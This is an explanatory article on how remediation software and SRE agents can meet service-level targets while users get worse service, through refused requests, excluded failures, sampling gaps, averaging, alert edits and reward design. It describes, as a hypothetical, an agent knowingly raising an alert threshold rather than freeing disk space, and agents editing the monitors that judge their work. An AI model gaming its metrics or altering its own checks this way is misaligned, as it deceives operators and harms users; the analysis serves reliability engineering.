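# Autonomous remediation systems gaming service-level objectives in production operations

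## Service-level objectives and the systems that defend them

Companies that run online services judge them by numeric targets for speed, errors and volume. The operators of a web shop, for example, might aim to answer 99.9% of requests without an error over four weeks. Software now does much of the work of meeting such targets. It adds servers when traffic rises, refuses requests when the servers cannot keep up and restarts processes that have stopped responding. Language-model agents have recently begun to investigate faults and change the running system themselves. The engineering discipline behind these practices is site reliability engineering (SRE), which began at Google more than twenty years ago and supplies most of their vocabulary.

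A program built to keep a service within its target can sometimes meet the target without improving the service for users, or while making it worse. How this happens depends on what the target measures and what the program can do.

### Indicators, objectives and error budgets

A service-level indicator (SLI) is a measurement used as a proxy for service quality, such as the share of requests answered within 100 milliseconds. A service-level objective (SLO) is a target for that indicator over a period, such as 99.9% over 28 days. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of its reliability workbook, recommends writing each indicator as good events divided by all events. The error budget is 100% minus the target. A service with a 99.9% objective that receives 10 million requests in the period may fail 0.1% of them, or 10,000. An outage that causes 5,000 failures uses half of that budget.

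Teams set an error budget because, according to Google, change is the largest source of outages, so a team that allowed itself no failures could never update anything. Google's *Service Level Objectives* describes how teams compare their failures so far with the budget when they decide whether to release new software. A contract with customers that attaches a rebate or penalty to a missed objective is called a service-level agreement.

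Operators care about whether users are satisfied, but nobody can measure that directly. Even a simple proxy, such as the share of home page loads that finish within 100 milliseconds, can be measured in several ways. Server logs omit requests that never reached the server. Test programs that load the page from outside catch those failures but may overlook problems that affect only some users. Code in the page itself comes closest to measuring what users experience but takes the most work to build. Google sensibly advises starting with whatever takes the least engineering work, so many services start with an indicator whose gaps their operators already know about.

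### What the systems read and what they can change

Google describes managing a service as a loop of measuring its indicators, comparing them with the objectives, working out what would close the gap, and doing it. A remediation system is any software that changes a running service to restore or protect its indicators without a person approving each step. These systems vary considerably in how much of the service they monitor and how much they can change.

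An autoscaler changes the number of copies of a program. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running programs in isolated packages called containers, includes one that runs every 15 seconds by default. Its rule, given in Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, is to multiply the current number of copies by the ratio of a metric's measured value to its target, and round up. With average processor use at 90% and a target of 60%, four copies become six. The autoscaler can change only the number of copies, and unless an operator gives it another metric, it has no information about whether users are getting correct answers.

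A load shedder refuses some requests so that the server can finish the rest in time. It typically reads the server's own load, such as processor use, and can only accept or refuse requests. It is supposed to protect goodput, the rate of requests that the server answers correctly and soon enough for the client to use the answer. *Using load shedding to avoid overload*, Yanacek's account of practice at Amazon, distinguishes goodput from throughput, which counts every request sent to the server.

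A health check is an automatic probe used to decide whether a component counts as working. It may be as simple as a web request to a fixed address. According to Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes*, any reply with a status code from 200 to 399 counts as a success, whatever it contains, and a container with no probe counts as healthy. By default, after three failures in a row, Kubernetes restarts the container or stops sending it traffic, depending on the type of probe.

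A runbook is a written procedure for a known fault, and an automated runbook is a script that carries out the procedure when a particular alert fires. The script checks and changes only what its author anticipated. The distinction between automated runbooks and agents is starting to become less clear. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) presents a system that writes and edits its own playbooks, each combining plain-language guidance with reusable scripts for inspecting and mitigating a fault.

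The consultancy Gartner introduced the term AIOps (artificial intelligence for IT operations) in 2016 for machine learning applied to operational data. The data are mostly metrics (numbers over time), logs (records of events) and traces (the path of one request through many components). In *A Survey of AIOps in the Era of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) found that earlier work on automatic remediation generally stopped at sorting incidents or recommending a solution, and a tool that only recommends solutions is not a remediation system.

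An SRE agent is a language-model agent that diagnoses or repairs faults in running services. According to *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, the data they must reason across include configuration, metrics, logs and traces. They act through the same kinds of tools as a human engineer. Google runs one called AI Operator, which *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes as a first responder to alerts. It tests several explanations in parallel and then selects a mitigation. An engineer must approve the mitigation for critical operations, but the agent handles minor incidents alone, subject to automatic safety checks. After acting, it waits for a set time, then stops if the alert has cleared or investigates again if the incident continues.

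Unlike an autoscaler, an agent with an administrator's tools can edit the rule that triggers an alert, if its permissions allow it.

### Mitigation and repair

A mitigation stops the harm to users, whether or not it removes the cause. A repair removes the cause so that the fault does not return. In *Anatomy of an Incident*, Sachto and Walcer (2022) compare mitigation to putting a bucket under a leaking roof before climbing up to look for the hole.

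Operators usually mitigate an incident before looking for its cause, because finding the cause can take hours and users suffer throughout. Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, proposes judging incident response by the time to mitigate instead of the time to fix, and recommends keeping a few actions ready that work without a full understanding of the fault. The most common is rolling back to the previous version of the software. Others are moving traffic to another site, adding capacity, blocking a single abusive user, or running the service in a reduced form. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* tells engineers to ignore the instinct to look for the root cause during a major outage, but to preserve logs and other evidence for later.

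A mitigation's failure can take a while to show. Mace describes an engineer who moves traffic away from a failing server after a bad release, then sees the same errors half an hour later when the next server receives the same release. During that half hour, the indicators look the same as they would after a real repair. A person or program that stops work when the indicators recover will therefore treat the mitigation as a repair.

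### Gaming and its three causes

Gaming means improving an indicator without improving the service it measures, or while making that service worse. It doesn't require intent, so even a fixed formula can do it. Gaming is an example of Goodhart's law, the general principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Gaming differs from ordinary malfunction because the number looks fine. Google's *Managing Load* describes an ordinary malfunction in which a faulty release burns processor time without doing any work, so an autoscaler keeps adding copies until it has used up the whole allowance of machines. The extra copies are expensive and useless, but processor use stays high and the operators can see that something is wrong.

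There are three reasons a metric can look fine while the service is failing. The first is a feedback loop that responds to its signal without accounting for what produced it. Google gives the example of an invented clothes shop, Dressy, which runs its app in three regions. To prevent overload, its servers return an error to new requests once processor use passes a threshold. A load balancer, the program that divides traffic among the regions, also reads processor use to estimate how much work each request takes. One busy morning, region A reaches the threshold slightly before the others. Refusing a request takes almost no processor time, so every refusal makes region A look more efficient, and the balancer sends it more traffic. Ten minutes later, region A is receiving 400 requests a second and returning errors to most of them, while two other regions of equal size receive 40 each. By the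 balancer's measure, all three regions are equally loaded. The balancer has no input that distinguishes errors from successful responses. Google proposes adding one by counting each error as if it had used 120% of the processor.

Another cause is an objective that omits something users care about. The example in Google's *Implementing SLOs* counts replies with server-error codes (500 to 599) as failures and all other replies as successes. Under that rule, turning users away with code 503 ("service unavailable") uses error budget, but turning them away with code 429 ("too many requests") does not. The same chapter warns about a storage service that holds a billion records from ten years but cannot read today's. Nearly all the data is available, but users are unhappy because they want today's. In both cases the controller may work as designed, and improving it would not help because the fault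 is in the definition of success.

The remaining cause is a system that can tell a real fix from a shortcut and takes the shortcut anyway. Suppose an agent reads the logs, establishes that a full disk is making customers' orders fail, and then raises the alert's threshold instead of freeing space. The agent's record would contain evidence that its action left customers no better off. "Knowing" here means that the system had this information and used it, which leaves open whether it was aware or malicious. A language-model agent could know in this sense, but an autoscaler's formula could not. An agent that mistook the alert for noise would leave behind the same raised threshold, so an investigator needs the record of what the agent read and wrote before it acted to tell the two cases apart.

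The causes can overlap, since a knowing shortcut usually exploits an omission in the objective, but they call for different remedies. Blind feedback needs a better signal, and an incomplete objective needs rewriting. Both remedies also help against knowing shortcuts, but an agent that can search for further gaps may find them, so it is more important to limit what the agent can change.

### Why the line is hard to draw

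Nearly every action that could count as gaming is sometimes the right thing to do. Refusing traffic is the clearest example. When a server becomes so slow that clients give up waiting, its work for them is wasted, and many of them try again, which adds to the load. Yanacek describes how an overload can sustain itself this way, and how refusing requests early lets the server keep completing useful work. The same refusals can artificially improve latency statistics, since a fast rejection counts as a fast response unless someone excludes it. They can also delay or prevent the better remedy of adding machines, if the load shedder holds processor use at about the level that would trigger the autoscaler.

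Amazon's practice with health checks is equally hard to classify. Yanacek ranks the load balancer's health check above every other request to an overloaded server, including users' requests. The result is then a weaker indicator of how users are faring. There is a good reason for the ranking, though, because a server that misses its health checks temporarily drops out of service, which adds to the load on the others.

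The Kubernetes documentation recommends restarting a program that is deadlocked, meaning it is running but can make no progress, to keep the application available despite its bugs. If the program is instead slow because of heavy load, a restart removes capacity when the service most needs it, and the remaining copies may fail in turn.

Engineers silence alerts for good reasons, such as planned maintenance or a fault that a colleague is already working on. Changing what an indicator counts can also be legitimate. Honeycomb's *Ask Miss O11y*, an advice column from a company that sells monitoring software, recommends leaving artificial test traffic out of indicators. Otherwise, millions of successful test requests could keep a service within its objective while real users see errors, and failed tests could push it outside the objective when no user is affected. The same filter could also exclude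 a group of real customers whose requests keep failing.

The action alone is rarely enough to judge whether a remediation was sound. We also need to know what happened to the affected users, whether a better option was available at the time, and whether anyone later looked for the cause. Shedding traffic may be sound at the height of a surge but probably isn't three days later, when spare machines are sitting idle.

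Several kinds of evidence bear on these points, each with different weaknesses. Queueing calculations can show how far an indicator may diverge from the state of the service, but not how often it does. Experiments with learned controllers, which are programs that find their own rules by trial and error to improve a score, show which gaps optimization discovers under test conditions. Incident reports cover real outages that affected real users, but companies choose which ones to publish. Benchmarks such as *SREGym* and *SRE-Marathon* (2026) present agents with faults in live test systems, so the experimenters know the true cause and can compare it with what the agent did. Reports from deployed agents are closest to the practical question, but they often come from the firms that build the agents. Benchmarks and deployment reports matter most for studying shortcuts that agents take knowingly,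 because only these sources can include a record of what a language-model agent had read before it acted.

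## How a target can be met while users get worse service

Most service-level indicators divide good events by what O'Reilly's *Constructing SLIs to Inform SLOs* calls "valid events", so the choice of which events are valid can change the result substantially. Better service raises the fraction, but so does timing only the requests that got through, leaving failures out of the count, missing slow requests in the sample, averaging a bad hour into a good month, counting wrong answers as successes, or switching off the measurement. A short calculation for each method shows how far the indicator can differ from the service users receive.

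### Latency among the requests that get served

Take a server that handles requests one at a time, in order of arrival, and can finish 1,000 a second on average. Requests arrive at random, and the processing time for each also varies at random, with many short jobs and a few long ones. Queueing theorists call this model M/M/1. Write λ for the rate at which the server admits requests and μ for its capacity. As long as λ is below μ, the response time (waiting plus processing) follows an exponential distribution with rate μ − λ:

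P(response time > t) = e^(−(μ − λ)t)

Setting this probability to 1% gives the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of requests finish:

99th percentile = ln(100) / (μ − λ) ≈ 4.6 / (μ − λ)

The result depends only on the spare capacity, μ − λ. A server that admits 900 requests a second has 100 to spare, so its 99th-percentile latency is about 46 ms.

Suppose clients send 1,300 requests a second and a load shedder refuses 400 of them at random. The server still admits 900, and the 99th percentile latency is still 46 ms. The service would meet an objective of 50 ms for served requests, although only 69% of requests get an answer.

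Shedding is the right policy here. Without it, 1,300 requests arrive each second and 1,000 leave, so the backlog grows by 300 every second. Ten seconds into the surge, a new request waits three seconds behind 3,000 others. If clients give up after one second, requests that arrive more than 3.3 seconds into the surge are answered too late, unless the server checks for clients that have left. With shedding, 900 requests a second get a quick reply.

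*PARD* (2026) describes a system that drops requests early in chains of machine-learning models. In experiments on real systems, with a fixed number of servers and more traffic than they could handle, it achieved 11.9% to 132.9% more goodput than three alternatives. The simplest alternative soon missed its objective because it could not clear its backlog of requests.

The fault lies in the accounting. The same second of traffic, with 900 requests served and 400 refused, gives very different success rates depending on how the operator counts a refusal:

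| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 900 / 1,300 | 69% |
| Leave out | 900 / 900 | 100% |
| Count as successes | 1,300 / 1,300 | 100% |

The last row is what Google's example rule gives when the server refuses with code 429.

Counting the fast refusals as responses would also cut the median latency in this example from 6.9 ms to 3.3 ms. At the 60% shedding rate that Yanacek considers, the median response is a refusal, however slow the successful requests are. Amazon therefore keeps failed requests out of its latency figures. The resulting figures are accurate for the people who got an answer, but this method also produces the reassuring 46 ms, so a latency figure needs a count of refusals beside it.

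*VelServe* (2026), which presents a scheduler for language-model servers, reports results for both completed requests and all requests in a 100-minute run. Every completed request met its target for the time between tokens, the word fragments a model produces one after another. Of all requests, 95% met the full objective. That objective includes other conditions, so refusals and timeouts may not account for the whole gap.

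A crash can also improve measured latency, since the requests a server answered before crashing may all have been fast. The automatic tuner in *SLO-Guard* (2026) rejects any configuration that crashes the server, even if the measurements taken before the crash are within every latency and memory limit.

### Refusing requests that the server could have handled

At 800 requests a second, the same server has a 99th percentile of 23 ms. If the objective is 20 ms, the formula gives a required spare capacity of 4.6 / 0.020, or 230 requests a second, so the admitted load has to fall to 770. A controller that can only accept or refuse requests will meet the objective by refusing 30 a second, or about 4% of the traffic. That is 2.6 million requests a day that the server could have answered. A server 3% faster would have met the objective without refusing any.

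This leaves users worse off. Without refusals, about 15 requests a second take longer than 20 ms, by an average of 5 ms. With refusals, about 8 a second do. The controller turns away 30 requests a second to get about 7 fewer late answers. Goodput, the number of requests answered within 20 ms, falls from 785 a second to 762, while the share of served requests that meet the deadline rises from 98.2% to 99%.

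In the model with a 20 ms deadline, refusing requests starts to make sense at about 855 requests a second, because goodput rises with the admitted load up to that rate. Below it, every refusal reduces the number of people who get an answer in time, so a shedder active at 800 requests a second works against the purpose of the deadline.

Yanacek calls it a false positive when a server refuses a request despite having spare capacity, and says Amazon tries to keep the false positive rate at zero. In *Mastering Chaos*, a talk about their own company's load-shedding software, Gill and Shingala also warn that a limit set too low rejects requests and wastes capacity. Their slides show latency staying normal under heavy load once the shedder is running, but the latency graph would look just as good if the limit were far too low.

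Goodput catches this fault but rewards abandoning late requests. Under the usual formula, a request that has missed its deadline adds nothing to goodput, so a scheduler scores higher by working on another. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting SLO and Goodput Metrics in LLM Serving*, argue that this is unacceptable for a chatbot, whose users would rather have a slow answer than none. Yanacek recommends discarding requests whose clients have stopped waiting. The two positions are compatible because a program that has timed out can't use a late reply, but a person watching text appear on a screen usually can.

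### Choosing which requests count

The indicator here is the simple success rate:

success rate = good requests / valid requests

A failed request adds to the bottom of the fraction and not to the top, so declaring it invalid improves the result. Suppose a service receives a million requests in a period and fails 3,000 of them. Its success rate is 99.7%, short of a 99.9% objective. With 997,000 good requests, the objective leaves room for 997 failures:

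permitted failures = good requests × (1 − target) / target

Reclassifying 2,003 of the 3,000 failures is therefore enough to meet the target, although users still get all 3,000 errors. "Bot traffic" and "malformed request" would be plausible labels, and each is sometimes correct.

A careless definition of an indicator can leave out failures without anyone reclassifying them. Fisher's *Pitfalls in Measuring SLOs* gives an example in which an event is eligible if it "had an http status code", and good if the code was 200 and the reply took less than 500 ms. A connection that breaks before the reply has no status code, so it isn't counted. If a crashing server breaks 30,000 of a million connections and the service handles 969,500 of the others well, the indicator is 969,500 / 970,000, or 99.95%, but just under 97% of users' requests succeeded. Under this definition, a remediation system that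 kills a faulty server in the middle of its requests will score better than one that lets the server return errors.

The number of valid requests also falls when people stop trying. *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google-style online service that is down for three hours and then up for three. During the outage, users may only check now and then whether the service has come back. If they send 1,000 requests a minute when it is up and 100 when it is down, the success rate is 180,000 / 198,000, or 91%, even though the service was down half the time. Mukherji (2021), an engineer at Pinterest, gives a smaller example in which two of three requests succeed but the service is up for the user only a quarter of the time. An error page asking visitors to come back tomorrow would raise the success rate without restoring service, because fewer visitors would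 send requests that fail.

Retries have the opposite effect. Hauer and colleagues traced poor figures for a Gmail customer with more than 100,000 users to an outside application that kept trying to synchronize a handful of large mailboxes. Each retry added a failure. Google worked with the application's maker to fix the problem. Blocking the application would also have restored the success rate, but those few users' mailboxes would never have synchronized.

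### Slow requests that never enter the sample

A stall can keep the slowest requests out of the sample used to calculate a latency percentile. Many test programs send a request, wait for the reply and then send the next, so when the server freezes, the program stops sending and records only one slow request. Independent users would have kept sending requests during the freeze, and the number sent would have been the arrival rate multiplied by the length of the freeze. Tene (2015), in *How NOT to Measure Latency*, calls this problem coordinated omission.

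In Tene's example, a system answers 100 requests a second, each in 1 ms, for 100 seconds and then freezes for another 100 seconds. The test program records 10,000 results of 1 ms and one of 100 seconds, which gives a mean of 11 ms and a 99.99th percentile of 1 ms. If requests had kept arriving at the same rate, another 10,000 would have come in during the freeze, with waits ranging from 100 seconds down to 10 ms. The mean would then be about 25 seconds and the 99.99th percentile about 100 seconds.

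Tene then supposes that someone improves the system so that it slows to 5 ms per request instead of freezing. Users would be far better off, but the measured 99.99th percentile would rise from 1 ms to 5 ms. An automatic tuner that minimized this number would choose the version that freezes.

The problem affects any test with a fixed number of simulated users who each wait for a reply. In *Good Performance for Bad Days*, Brooker (2025) points out that a stall delays only one request per simulated user, and that such tests are unrealistically easy on the server because the load drops whenever it slows down. With ten simulated users, a one-second pause affects ten measurements. On the example server at 800 requests a second, 800 real requests would arrive during that pause, and the server would need four more seconds to clear the backlog. Brooker (2023) adds that another slow request may arrive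 before the queue has drained, which adds to the delays.

Test programs can also fail to produce the load that an operator requests. *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks* (Chandrasekar and Kramberger, 2026) reports that two common tools, set to send 1,000 requests a second to a simulated language-model server, reached only 146 and 443. Many newer tools instead cap the number of simultaneous requests, which holds down the arrival rate and hides latency spikes. But the main error in this study made the server look slower than it was. The overloaded test programs were slow to record replies, which added between 8 ms and 58 seconds to the measured latency of a simulator that had almost none. Because measurement errors can either raise or lower the reported latency, an operator can't correct for them by assuming that the true latency is higher.

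*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that timing each request from when the test should have sent it, rather than when it did, removes the omission. Measurements of real traffic can also leave out delays. Yanacek notes that in an extreme overload, requests can wait in network buffers so long that clients time out before the server reads them. If the server starts timing a request only when it reads it, the measurement will exclude that wait.

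### Averages over time, requests and customers

Monthly availability is good service divided by the total service users demanded. It doesn't depend on when the failures happened or who suffered them. With steady traffic, a 99.9% objective over 28 days permits a total outage of 40 minutes, whether it happens at night or when users need the service most.

Hauer and colleagues compare ten seconds of trouble every hour with six hours of trouble once a quarter. Both total about six hours a quarter, but in the first case users can usually just try again, while in the second they lose most of a working day. Google found a similar contrast in a month when Drive (file storage) and Hangouts (messaging) both had 99.972% availability on the paper's adjusted scale. Hangouts' shortfall came from a single four-hour episode, and Drive's came from continual short failures.

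Whether frequent short outages are worse than rare long ones depends on the user. Mogul and Wilkes (2019), in *Nines are Not Enough*, suggest that customers at a cash machine might prefer waiting an extra 15 seconds to making a second trip, while some distributed software takes so long to restart that a brief outage does lasting damage. A controller that restarts a component every hour to prevent a rare long failure could help one group and harm the other without changing the monthly figure.

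Thresholds create a larger gap between measured and actual service. Google's service-level agreement for G Suite, its office software, defined downtime as a user error rate above 5%. Hauer and colleagues object that this treats an error rate of 5% the same as 0.0001%, and 5.1% the same as 99%. A controller that held errors at 4.9% all month would record perfect uptime while about one request in twenty failed. Once errors passed 5%, its recorded uptime would be no worse if every request failed.

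Averaging over customers gives each one a weight equal to its share of the traffic:

overall success rate = Σ (requests from customer × customer's success rate) / Σ requests

In one Google product, 1% of users generated 62% of all events. Suppose everyone starts with an error rate of 0.1%, and a controller then shifts resources toward that 1%. Their error rate falls to 0.03% and everyone else's rises to 0.2%. The overall rate improves to 0.095% (0.62 × 0.03% + 0.38 × 0.2%), although 99% of users now see twice as many errors. A complete outage for a customer who sends 0.05% of the traffic would use up only half the error budget of a 99.9% objective.

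Averaging percentiles gives a number with no useful meaning. Tene lists the slowest response in each of 15 successive minutes. These average 42, although one was 601 and none of the others exceeded 8. Request percentiles also understate how often users get slow responses, because each user makes many requests. A user who visits five pages with 40 items each makes 200 requests, and the chance that at least one is slower than the 99.9th percentile is 1 − 0.999^200, or 18%.

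The same problem arises within a single reply from a language model, where a common target is the average time per token. *PolyServe* (2025) observes that a provider can meet this target by holding tokens back and releasing them all at once. A reply of 100 tokens that takes four seconds averages 40 ms per token, even if the user sees nothing new for most of that time.

Limiting the longest gap between tokens prevents that trick but permits another. Suppose a server produces 50 tokens at 20 ms intervals, stalls for a second, then produces 50 more. If it sends each token immediately, the longest gap is about one second. If it releases one every 40 ms instead, the longest gap is 40 ms, but the last token arrives a second later. Wang and colleagues tried this kind of delay on a real serving system. The delay made the gaps nearly constant but didn't reduce the time users spent waiting for something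 to read.

### Wrong or late answers that count as successes

Many services judge success by the status code and the response time:

success rate = replies with a success code within the time limit / all requests

The formula does not take the content of the reply into account. *The Four Golden Signals*, a set of notes on monitoring, lists wrong content as an implicit error, alongside explicit errors such as code 500. Detecting an implicit error requires checking the content of the reply.

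Suppose a shop's search service sends each query to 20 servers, each holding part of the catalogue, and each server has a 99% chance of replying within 100 ms, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 do so is 0.99^20, or 82%, so a service that waits for every reply meets a 100 ms limit on 82% of searches. If it instead returns whatever has arrived when the time is up, it meets the limit every time, but 18% of searches silently omit part of the catalogue, and a customer may conclude that the shop doesn't sell the item. Returning partial results may still be the better design, since they are often more useful than a delay. Google suggests a separate indicator for such services, such as the share of searches that used the whole collection.

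Returning wrong answers to some requests can also speed up the correct ones, because the server has less work to do. If the example server receives 900 requests a second and answers 10% of them with an empty page that takes almost no work, only 810 requests a second need real processing. The 99th percentile latency falls from 46 ms to 24 ms, and the success rate stays at 100% because the empty pages count as successes.

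A correct response can also count as a success even if the user has already given up. In the earlier example of overload without shedding, the server finishes 1,000 requests a second, but only after the clients have given up on them. Yanacek notes that the server has then returned a successful response while the client has seen an error. Availability calculated from the server's own log would be 100% while goodput is zero.

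### Removing the probe or the alert

The simplest way to stop an alarm is to change what feeds it. A typical alert fires when enough recent measurements exceed a threshold:

alert if (number of the last n measurements above the threshold) ≥ k

Raising the alert's threshold or k, or stopping the measurements, prevents the alert from firing. Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests a second, 4% of them fail, and the alert threshold is 1%. Raising the threshold to 5% clears the alert, but 144,000 requests an hour still fail.

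Stopping the measurements works only if the alert treats missing data as a sign of health, and some alerts do so for good reasons. CloudWatch, Amazon's cloud monitoring service, can be set to count missing measurements as within the threshold. AWS re:Post's *Understanding CloudWatch Alarm Evaluation* recommends this setting for error counts that appear only when errors occur, because the alarm would otherwise lack data whenever the service is healthy. With this setting, the alarm cannot distinguish a service with no errors from one whose error reporter has crashed. By default, the alarm moves to a separate "insufficient data" state when there are too few measurements to judge.

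Probes have a similar weakness. If an operator tests a service from ten cities and one test fails, the success rate is 90%. Deleting the failing test raises the rate to 100%, but users in that city still have the same problem, and the operator has lost the only sign of it.

A remediation system needs permission to edit the monitoring to use this route, whereas the others involve changing traffic, replies or definitions. Mogul and Wilkes advise customers not to rely on a cloud provider's own report on whether it met its objectives, because the provider has an interest in the result. A remediation system that can edit the alerts used to judge its work poses the same problem inside a company.

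### Whether a system uses the gap

Arithmetic can show that a gap exists, but the estimate of its size depends on the assumptions. Real traffic comes in bursts and processing times are rarely exponential, so an actual server might need to refuse 1% of its traffic or 10% to meet the 20 ms target. The incentive to refuse traffic would remain, because admitting less work shortens queues.

Calculations of this kind cannot show that a system uses the gap. To do so, the system must have an action that affects the relevant part of the formula, and something must lead it to choose that action. Autoscalers and load shedders lack the necessary actions for most of these routes. An SRE agent with broad permissions might have the actions for all of them but never use them this way.

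A distorted indicator is not enough evidence that a system is gaming its target. Hauer and colleagues found skewed figures at Google, but these came from very active users and a misbehaving mail application, and no controller was optimizing the score. To find out whether optimization leads a system to meet its target while service gets worse, researchers have to give it a score to optimize and observe what it does. Learned autoscalers allow a fairly direct test because their designers define the score as a reward function.

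## Experiments with learned autoscalers and overload controllers

In reinforcement learning, the score is called the reward. The controller receives it after each action and gradually comes to favor the actions that raise it.

A learned autoscaler could in principle meet a latency target by making the service refuse requests, return errors or let requests time out. Whether it would do so depends on how the reward treats these lost requests and whether the autoscaler can cause them. An evaluation would reveal the problem only if it counted lost requests.

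### Rewards built on response time

Qiu, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *FIRM*, trained a controller for applications made of many small services. It sets each service's limits on five resources: processor time, memory bandwidth, cache, disk bandwidth and network bandwidth. The reward for one service is:

reward = α × 5 × (target latency / current latency) + (1 − α) × (sum of the five utilization ratios)

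Each utilization ratio is the amount of a resource in use divided by its limit, and α sets the balance between low latency and efficient resource use. If no message arrives, the controller treats the service as meeting its objective and sets the latency ratio to 1. This is reasonable when there is no traffic, but the same thing happens when a fault elsewhere stops requests from reaching the service. For example, if α is one half, a service running at twice its target latency with 40% utilization has a reward of 2.25. If its requests stop arriving and utilization falls to zero, the reward rises to 2.5.

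FIRM has no direct way to cause this, because it cannot refuse requests and every resource limit has a floor. A service short of processor time would usually answer slowly, which lowers the reward. Qiu and colleagues report that FIRM had up to 16 times fewer SLO violations than the standard Kubernetes autoscaler and requested up to 62% less processor capacity.

Hu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *MSARS*, divide a response-time term by a utilization term:

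reward = Q / U

Q = 1 if the response time is within the target, and e^(−((response time − target) / target)²) if not

U = 1 + the average over machines of Σ |preferred utilization − actual utilization|³

Q falls toward zero as the service slows down. U is 1 when every machine is as busy as the designers prefer, and it grows as machines become busier or idler. Response time is measured from sending a request to receiving its result, so a request that never produces a result has no response time. The controller can change the number and size of a service's copies. In tests on a demonstration web shop, it had 38% fewer SLO violations than an earlier reinforcement-learning autoscaler and used 8% fewer resources. The evaluation does not report lost requests.

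### Adding a term for successful requests

Shaikh, Reali and Femminella (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, include lost requests in the reward. Their autoscaler manages small programs that run on demand on computers near their users, and its reward has four parts:

reward = 0.55 × latency term + 0.25 × processor term + 0.12 × success term + 0.08 × stability term

The latency term is 1 when average latency is 20 ms or less. It falls linearly to 0.5 at 50 ms and is negative above that. The success term is 1 if at least 99% of requests succeed, and otherwise it is the logarithm of the success ratio. Errors and 20-second timeouts count as failures. The success term drops from 1 to about −0.01 just below 99%, then falls slowly, to −0.69 when half of all requests fail.

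Suppose a service with a 20 ms target receives 1,000 requests. It could answer all of them in an average of 50 ms, or lose some and answer the rest in 20 ms. The table compares the rewards for these two outcomes, assuming that average latency excludes lost requests and that the utilization and stability terms stay at their best values or do not change.

| Outcome | Hu and colleagues: reward | Shaikh and colleagues: latency part | Success part | Latency and success together |
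|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answered in 50 ms | 0.11 | 0.275 | 0.120 | 0.395 |
| 990 answered in 20 ms | 1.00 | 0.550 | 0.120 | 0.670 |
| 500 answered in 20 ms | 1.00 | 0.550 | −0.083 | 0.467 |

Both rewards are higher when the service loses half its requests than when it answers them all slowly. The reward used by Shaikh and colleagues includes a success term, but it would still be higher for the faster service until that service had lost more than 70% of its requests. In practice, losing half the requests would also leave the machines less busy. But the reward used by Hu and colleagues would still be 0.89 even if utilization of one resource fell 50 percentage points below the preferred level.

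The comparison reverses if the monitoring system records each lost request as a very slow one. Five hundred 20-second entries would raise the average to about 10 seconds and sharply reduce both rewards. How the system handles missing responses therefore matters more here than the weights do.

The edge autoscaler cannot make this trade directly. Once a minute, it chooses a target for processor use, which the standard Kubernetes autoscaler follows, and multiplies the recorded test traffic by one, two or three, so it cannot admit less than the recorded traffic. It could lose requests by running too few copies, but that would normally slow the remaining requests as well.

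In tests, the autoscaler kept average latency within 50 ms for 98.8% of the run, compared with 43.5% for the standard autoscaler at a fixed target. The results table omits the success ratio, but it can be roughly estimated. When Shaikh and colleagues varied the weight on the success term from half to one and a half times its normal value, a range of 0.12, the average reward changed by 0.120. The success term must therefore have averaged about 1, its maximum, so the autoscaler almost never lost more than 1% of requests.

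The processor term has a weakness that is easier to exploit, because it compares processor use with a target that the controller chooses. At the reported average use of about 16%, a target of 30% earns 0.92 and a target of 90% earns 0.11. The trained controller chose 30%, the lowest setting, most of the time in every run. It may have learned to choose a target that is easier to meet. But a low target also makes Kubernetes add copies sooner, which reduces latency and earns a larger reward. The published results cannot distinguish between these explanations, but retraining the controller with a fixed reference level in the processor term would help.

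### A bonus for acting during a violation

*SAIR* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to scale chains of machine-learning programs. The model's weights stay fixed, and it learns from its prompt, which includes up to 15 earlier situations with the action taken and the reward received. The reward combines five parts, none of which counts failed requests: the improvement in latency, the change in cost, a penalty for missing the latency target, a comparison with the best combinations of latency and cost so far, and a bonus for acting during a violation.

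When the 99th-percentile latency is above its target, the bonus is:

bonus = 0.3 × (latency / target − 1) × size of the action

The size of an action includes one point for each copy, whether added or removed, smaller amounts for changes to processor, memory and GPU allocations, and half a point for each stage of the chain that changes. If latency is 240 ms against a target of 200 ms and the controller removes one copy from each of two stages, the action has a size of 3 and earns a bonus of 0.18, plus a little more for the lower cost.

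If the removal raised latency to 260 ms, the penalty for missing the target would grow by 0.25, more than cancelling the bonus. The formula is therefore more likely to encourage needless changes than seriously harmful ones. Su and colleagues report neither problem. When they removed the bonus in tests on a text-generation service, 99th-percentile latency rose by 11.4% and throughput fell by 2.7%, so the bonus seems to have helped overall.

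SAIR can cause timeouts because it can reduce a stage's share of the graphics processor to 10%. In a side experiment, Su and colleagues compared SAIR with a simpler controller that repeated the stored action from the most similar past situation. After the load rose by 70%, the two controllers had comparable 99th-percentile latency, but in two of three paired runs the simpler one had four to eight times as many timeouts. Timeouts therefore need to be counted, since latency alone can hide such a difference in a running system as well as in calculations. Neither controller had learned to exploit this gap.

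### Spending the error budget

Some controllers are designed to let service get worse as long as it stays within the objective. *BACC* (Liu, Farkiani and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that has no reward function and tries to use as few copies of the service as possible without exceeding its error budget. The budget is the share of all requests offered to the service that may return an error or take longer than 500 ms. Refusing a request therefore uses some of the budget.

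Every five minutes, BACC forecasts the coming peak in demand and adjusts the forecast using its recent errors. When little of the error budget remains, it allows for a large forecast error and adds more copies of the service; when plenty remains, it allows for less error, which raises the risk of having too few copies.

Liu and colleagues replayed two 24-hour traffic records on a Kubernetes cluster with a budget of 5%. On the steadier record, BACC used 16.7% fewer copies than the standard autoscaler, but 3.8% of requests were bad, compared with 1.9% under the standard autoscaler. The difference was about 230,000 of the day's 12.4 million requests. On the other record, which had sharp bursts, BACC used about 50% more copies than the standard autoscaler and reduced bad requests from 9.7% to 4.3%.

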